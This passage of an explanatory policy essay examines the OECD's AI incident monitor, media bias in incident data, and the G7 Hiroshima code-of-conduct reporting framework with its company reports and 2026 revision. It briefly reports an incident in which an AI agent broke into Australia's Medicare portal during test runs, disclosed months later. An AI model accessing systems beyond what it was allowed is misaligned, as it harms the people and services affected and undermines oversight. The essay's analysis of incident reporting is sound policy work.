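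The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). It sorts AIM's records into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some themes have a growing share of the coverage, some have a shrinking share, and others come and go. Suppose AIM adds 300 records one month, 30 of them about privacy, and 600 in the same month a year later, 45 about privacy. Privacy's share has fallen from 10% to 7.5%, although the number of privacy records has risen by half. A government can use the OECD's themes to see where attention is moving, but a problem may be getting worse even if its theme is labelled "declining".

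### What the news leaves out

The Medicare breach happened in June, but AIM could not have recorded it before it became public. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the Australian government's disclosure on 24 September. The event might never have entered any database if OpenAI had not reviewed its old test runs.

Many harms stay hidden for longer. A job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects may never learn that a program was involved, and so can't report it to a journalist. Companies know more, but they keep most of their incident data confidential, according to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), in which Ukraine's national repository of academic texts summarises the OECD's trends paper. Daniel Atherton of the AI Incident Database told TIME that all the world's reporting was "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms".

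Which incidents reach the news depends partly on what interests journalists. Robots were among the most prominent subjects in the AI Incident Database's records from 2015 to 2018, but coverage of them then fell sharply. The database's own analysis interpreted this as a shift in journalists' focus. Robots may also have become safer, but that can't be determined from coverage alone.

Language also affects which incidents are recorded. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that much of the work behind 109 new entries from February to April 2026 went into finding incidents the database had previously missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world. The gap partly reflects where the database's editors had looked. AIM searches automatically, but it still relies on a country having news outlets that cover AI and that Event Registry includes.

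The OECD accepts much of this criticism. It says AIM probably captures only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards and calls the data "a useful starting point". It ranks outlets within their own countries to try to keep large English-language publishers from dominating the summaries. This can improve the description of an event, but it cannot add events that no outlet reported. The OECD's plans to include court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions would do more to fill that gap, because these sources can reveal harm that journalists missed.

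### Whether AIM can guide regulation

Russo argued for AIM at two sessions of the Internet Governance Forum in December 2024. She said people talk a lot about risk in the abstract, and AIM would show where risks materialise and "where is it that causes the most harm", according to Digital Watch's transcript. In the other session, published by the IGF, she linked this to choosing which uses to treat as high-risk and described AIM as a reporting framework harmonised across countries. AIM was not yet such a framework, since it was collecting news and the Global Partnership on AI had approved the common criteria only days earlier.

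Her principle is sensible because, without evidence, lawmakers may regulate the uses that sound most frightening and overlook ordinary office software that wrongly denies people benefits. Officials can use AIM to see that a kind of harm is real and to find cases to investigate. For instance, a government that had never considered AI-generated images of children would find lawsuits about them in AIM.

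But a government cannot tell from AIM which uses of AI are most likely to harm people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and harms 50 of them, while a program that advises judges on bail assesses 10,000 defendants and harms five. If every case reaches the news, the chatbot will have ten times as many records, even though it harms one user in two million and the bail program harms one defendant in 2,000. A regulator needs to know how many people each system affects to calculate these rates. AIM does not collect that number, and the OECD's reporting form records only how broadly a system is deployed, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries.

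Evidence of past harm is also a poor guide to rare but very large dangers. A government that waits for an AI disaster before calling a use high-risk will act too late. Near misses could give earlier warning, and the OECD was right to include them in its definitions. But a near miss that only the developer has noticed will not make the news unless someone discloses it.

Mandatory reporting could fill part of the gap. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, both require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but according to TIME, only the most serious or safety-critical cases meet the threshold. A breach like the one in Australia, with no known injury and no personal data taken, could fall below it, and governments would still depend on the developer to tell them voluntarily.

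## Reporting under the G7 code of conduct for AI developers

Governments depend on AI developers to disclose what outsiders cannot see. To encourage disclosure, the OECD runs a voluntary questionnaire for the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. The OECD asks every developer the same questions, based on the G7's code of conduct, and publishes the answers.

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. According to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the G7's digital ministers adopted a set of documents that included the code that December, and its leaders then endorsed them. The code, which carries no penalty for companies that ignore it, lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. These include finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life,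 reporting publicly on their systems, helping users recognise AI-made content and supporting technical standards.

At first, nobody could tell who was following the code. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 committed in the Trento Declaration to monitoring the code's use with the OECD's help. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it that summer with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The organisations included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and AI compliance firms. When the OECD launched the final questionnaire in February 2025, 13 companies had already pledged to complete it.

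### How an organisation reports

An organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts:

| Part | Questions | What the organisation describes |
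|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it classifies risks, tests systems before release, and uses incident reports and outside experts |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it reduces risks and protects privacy, copyright and its unreleased models |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about its systems' abilities, limits, test results and training data |
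| Governance and incident management | 8 | How it trains staff, updates policies, records incidents and tells others about them |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | How users can recognise an AI system or AI-made content |
| Research and investment | 4 | Its work on safety and on social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Its projects for public benefit and its support for digital education |

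Many of the questions have several parts. One on security, for example, also covers how often the organisation reviews its protections and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The Secretariat then checks that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat does not check whether the answers are true. The OECD publishes each report in full and lists the organisation under a Hiroshima "brand", which it says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

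Organisations must report again at least every 12 months or risk losing their place on the list. The OECD may also remove an organisation that acts contrary to its own report. Since the Secretariat does not check the answers, it would probably learn of such a case from someone else, such as a regulator, a journalist or an employee.

### The first reports

The first reports appeared on 22 April 2025. The OECD counted 19 when it announced them in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, though Yoichi Iida later put the number at 20. Bogen and colleagues found 24 by late November, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the first round. All 13 companies that had pledged to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, did so.

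Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, though all three belong to the G7. Most were large companies, but a South Korean school also submitted a report.

The OECD's September 2025 analysis, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, covers 20 of these submissions. It compares what the organisations wrote under each of the seven headings, so it shows what they report doing. The OECD calls the findings preliminary.

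Organisations described assessing risks by combining measurements with expert judgement. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds and would add safeguards if a model reached one. Larger technology firms had more advanced ways to assess risks to society as a whole, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis.

Many organisations tested their systems through red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and some used AI tools to help. They also tested systems in secure environments and released them in stages.

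Companies with consumer products published "model cards" or "system cards", which describe an AI system and its limits. Companies that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed this information in contracts, which the public usually cannot read. Organisations often worked with governments and academics, but less with civil society.

Most organisations told users when AI was involved, through their policies or the design of their products, but far fewer could mark the content itself. Watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials, which record where a file came from, "remain limited beyond some large firms", according to the OECD (2025). A notice inside an image generator does not help someone who later sees the image on social media, but a mark in the file might if it survives copying.

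The OECD's summary mostly describes these practices with words such as "many" and "most", so it is hard to tell how common each one is. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) blamed the wide variation between reports partly on the unstructured form. Hersey also noticed that companies emphasized EU legislation when explaining their approach to governance, although the G7 code is separate from EU law.

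### Two answers to one question

The form's first question is how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answers only by referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub, a collection of pages on the company's website.

OpenAI's report of the same title and date also refers to a company document, its Preparedness Framework, but summarises the method. OpenAI tracks several categories of risk and uses a scorecard to record a model's capability level and the risk that remains after safeguards. A model that scores "High" for capability requires safeguards.

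Under the OECD's rules, a reference to another page counts as an answer as long as the page is accessible. Readers can learn something about OpenAI's method from the report, but have to go elsewhere for Anthropic's. This does not show that OpenAI manages risk better, since Anthropic may publish just as much on its hub. But a company can rewrite its web pages at any time, so readers might later be unable to find out what Anthropic's answer was in April 2025.

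Some of Anthropic's other answers are fuller. For example, it explains that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and must acknowledge the policies every year. Even so, its report is 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. They found that about a third of all reports relied heavily on links, and suggested that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail on an open-ended form, even though they have the staff to give more.

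### Russo's case for reporting

Russo described the project at the Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, two months before the launch. She said the code could be rather high-level and that reporting would bring it closer to what companies have to do in practice. She added that reporting would also respond to the need for transparency and accountability, and that companies outside the G7 could take part.

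By the next forum, in June 2025, the first reports were public, and Russo made the stronger claim that companies were both committing to the principles and "demonstrating that companies are acting upon these principles", according to the transcript in the IGF's *High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025). She added that countries and companies could learn from what others were doing, and pointed to the last part of the form, where companies had described working with governments and civil society to spread the use of AI in important sectors.

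Some evidence supports her argument about learning. Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. They could also compare their practices with those of their peers. These are the participants' own impressions. No similar evidence has turned up of governments changing a policy because of the reports.

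### What the reports can't prove

The claim that the reports demonstrate action is harder to defend, because the answers are companies' own accounts. Bogen and colleagues, most of them from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology in the United States, reviewed the 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and held interviews. They found that most answers were general and difficult to verify. Organisations described their red teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most also did not distinguish their current practices from their plans, so a reader could mistake a planned safeguard for a working one.

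Ansgar Koene of EY, an accounting and consulting firm, spoke at the same session as Russo in June 2025. He said that giving users confidence would require reliable, repeatable assessments of how organisations put their governance into practice. EY advises clients on AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in such work.

The original form includes a question on how organisations share information about incidents, but none on how quickly they do so. A company could therefore describe its disclosure policy truthfully and still disclose an incident as slowly as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

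Participation is also optional. Meta is not among the 24, although its policy director Melinda Claybaugh called the Hiroshima process important at the June session. A task force of 17 organisations informed the design of the form, but fewer than half of them submitted a report. Companies with good practices presumably have more reason to take part, so the reports may make the industry look more careful than it is.

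Iida, who moderated the session, raised a more practical problem. He said there was much to learn from the reports, but that they were a "little bit difficult to read and understand". Iida is a former official of Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, so he was unlikely to be hostile to it.

Bogen and colleagues report that thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers. These differences make the reports harder to compare, because a reader may be comparing one company's general policy with another's tests of a single product.

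Scores or rankings would make comparison easier, and researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed such a system after interviewing 11 of the reporting organisations. Participants strongly objected that it could punish companies for honesty and discourage them from taking part. The worry is reasonable while nobody checks the answers, because a company that admitted a weakness could rank below one that hid it. Bogen and colleagues suggested the milder step of letting readers filter reports by type and size of organisation and showing which parts an independent auditor had reviewed. They also wanted governments to consider favouring companies with good reports in procurement, to strengthen the incentive to take part.

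### The 2026 questionnaire

The OECD (2026) changed the form in response to many of these complaints, launching version 2.0 on 28 May after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so a reader can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out.

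Version 2.0 does less about verification, and the OECD's published rules for the pilot still exclude checking the substance of reports. Microsoft, which files reports itself, took part in the OECD-led task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia. Companies know which questions they can realistically answer, but they have little reason to push for questions that would expose their weaknesses.

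More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by its launch. They included Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Google or Anthropic, which had both reported in 2025. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, so at least 20 of the organisations that had pledged did not report in those months. Organisations can still submit at any time, and the OECD will include reports received by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

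Russo helped analyse the new answers in two OECD blog posts. She and two co-authors introduced the 31 reports in *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026. She was also first author of *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, in which she and Eunseo Dana Choi found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Of those 26, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they include agents in risk management throughout a system's life.

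Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. This matters because an agent that can only read documents is much less dangerous than the same model with access to a company's payments. The other 18 may also assess whole systems without having mentioned it, and the eight may do so less thoroughly than they suggest. Still, the OECD can compare these figures with next year's, which it could not easily do with the long and varied answers of 2025.
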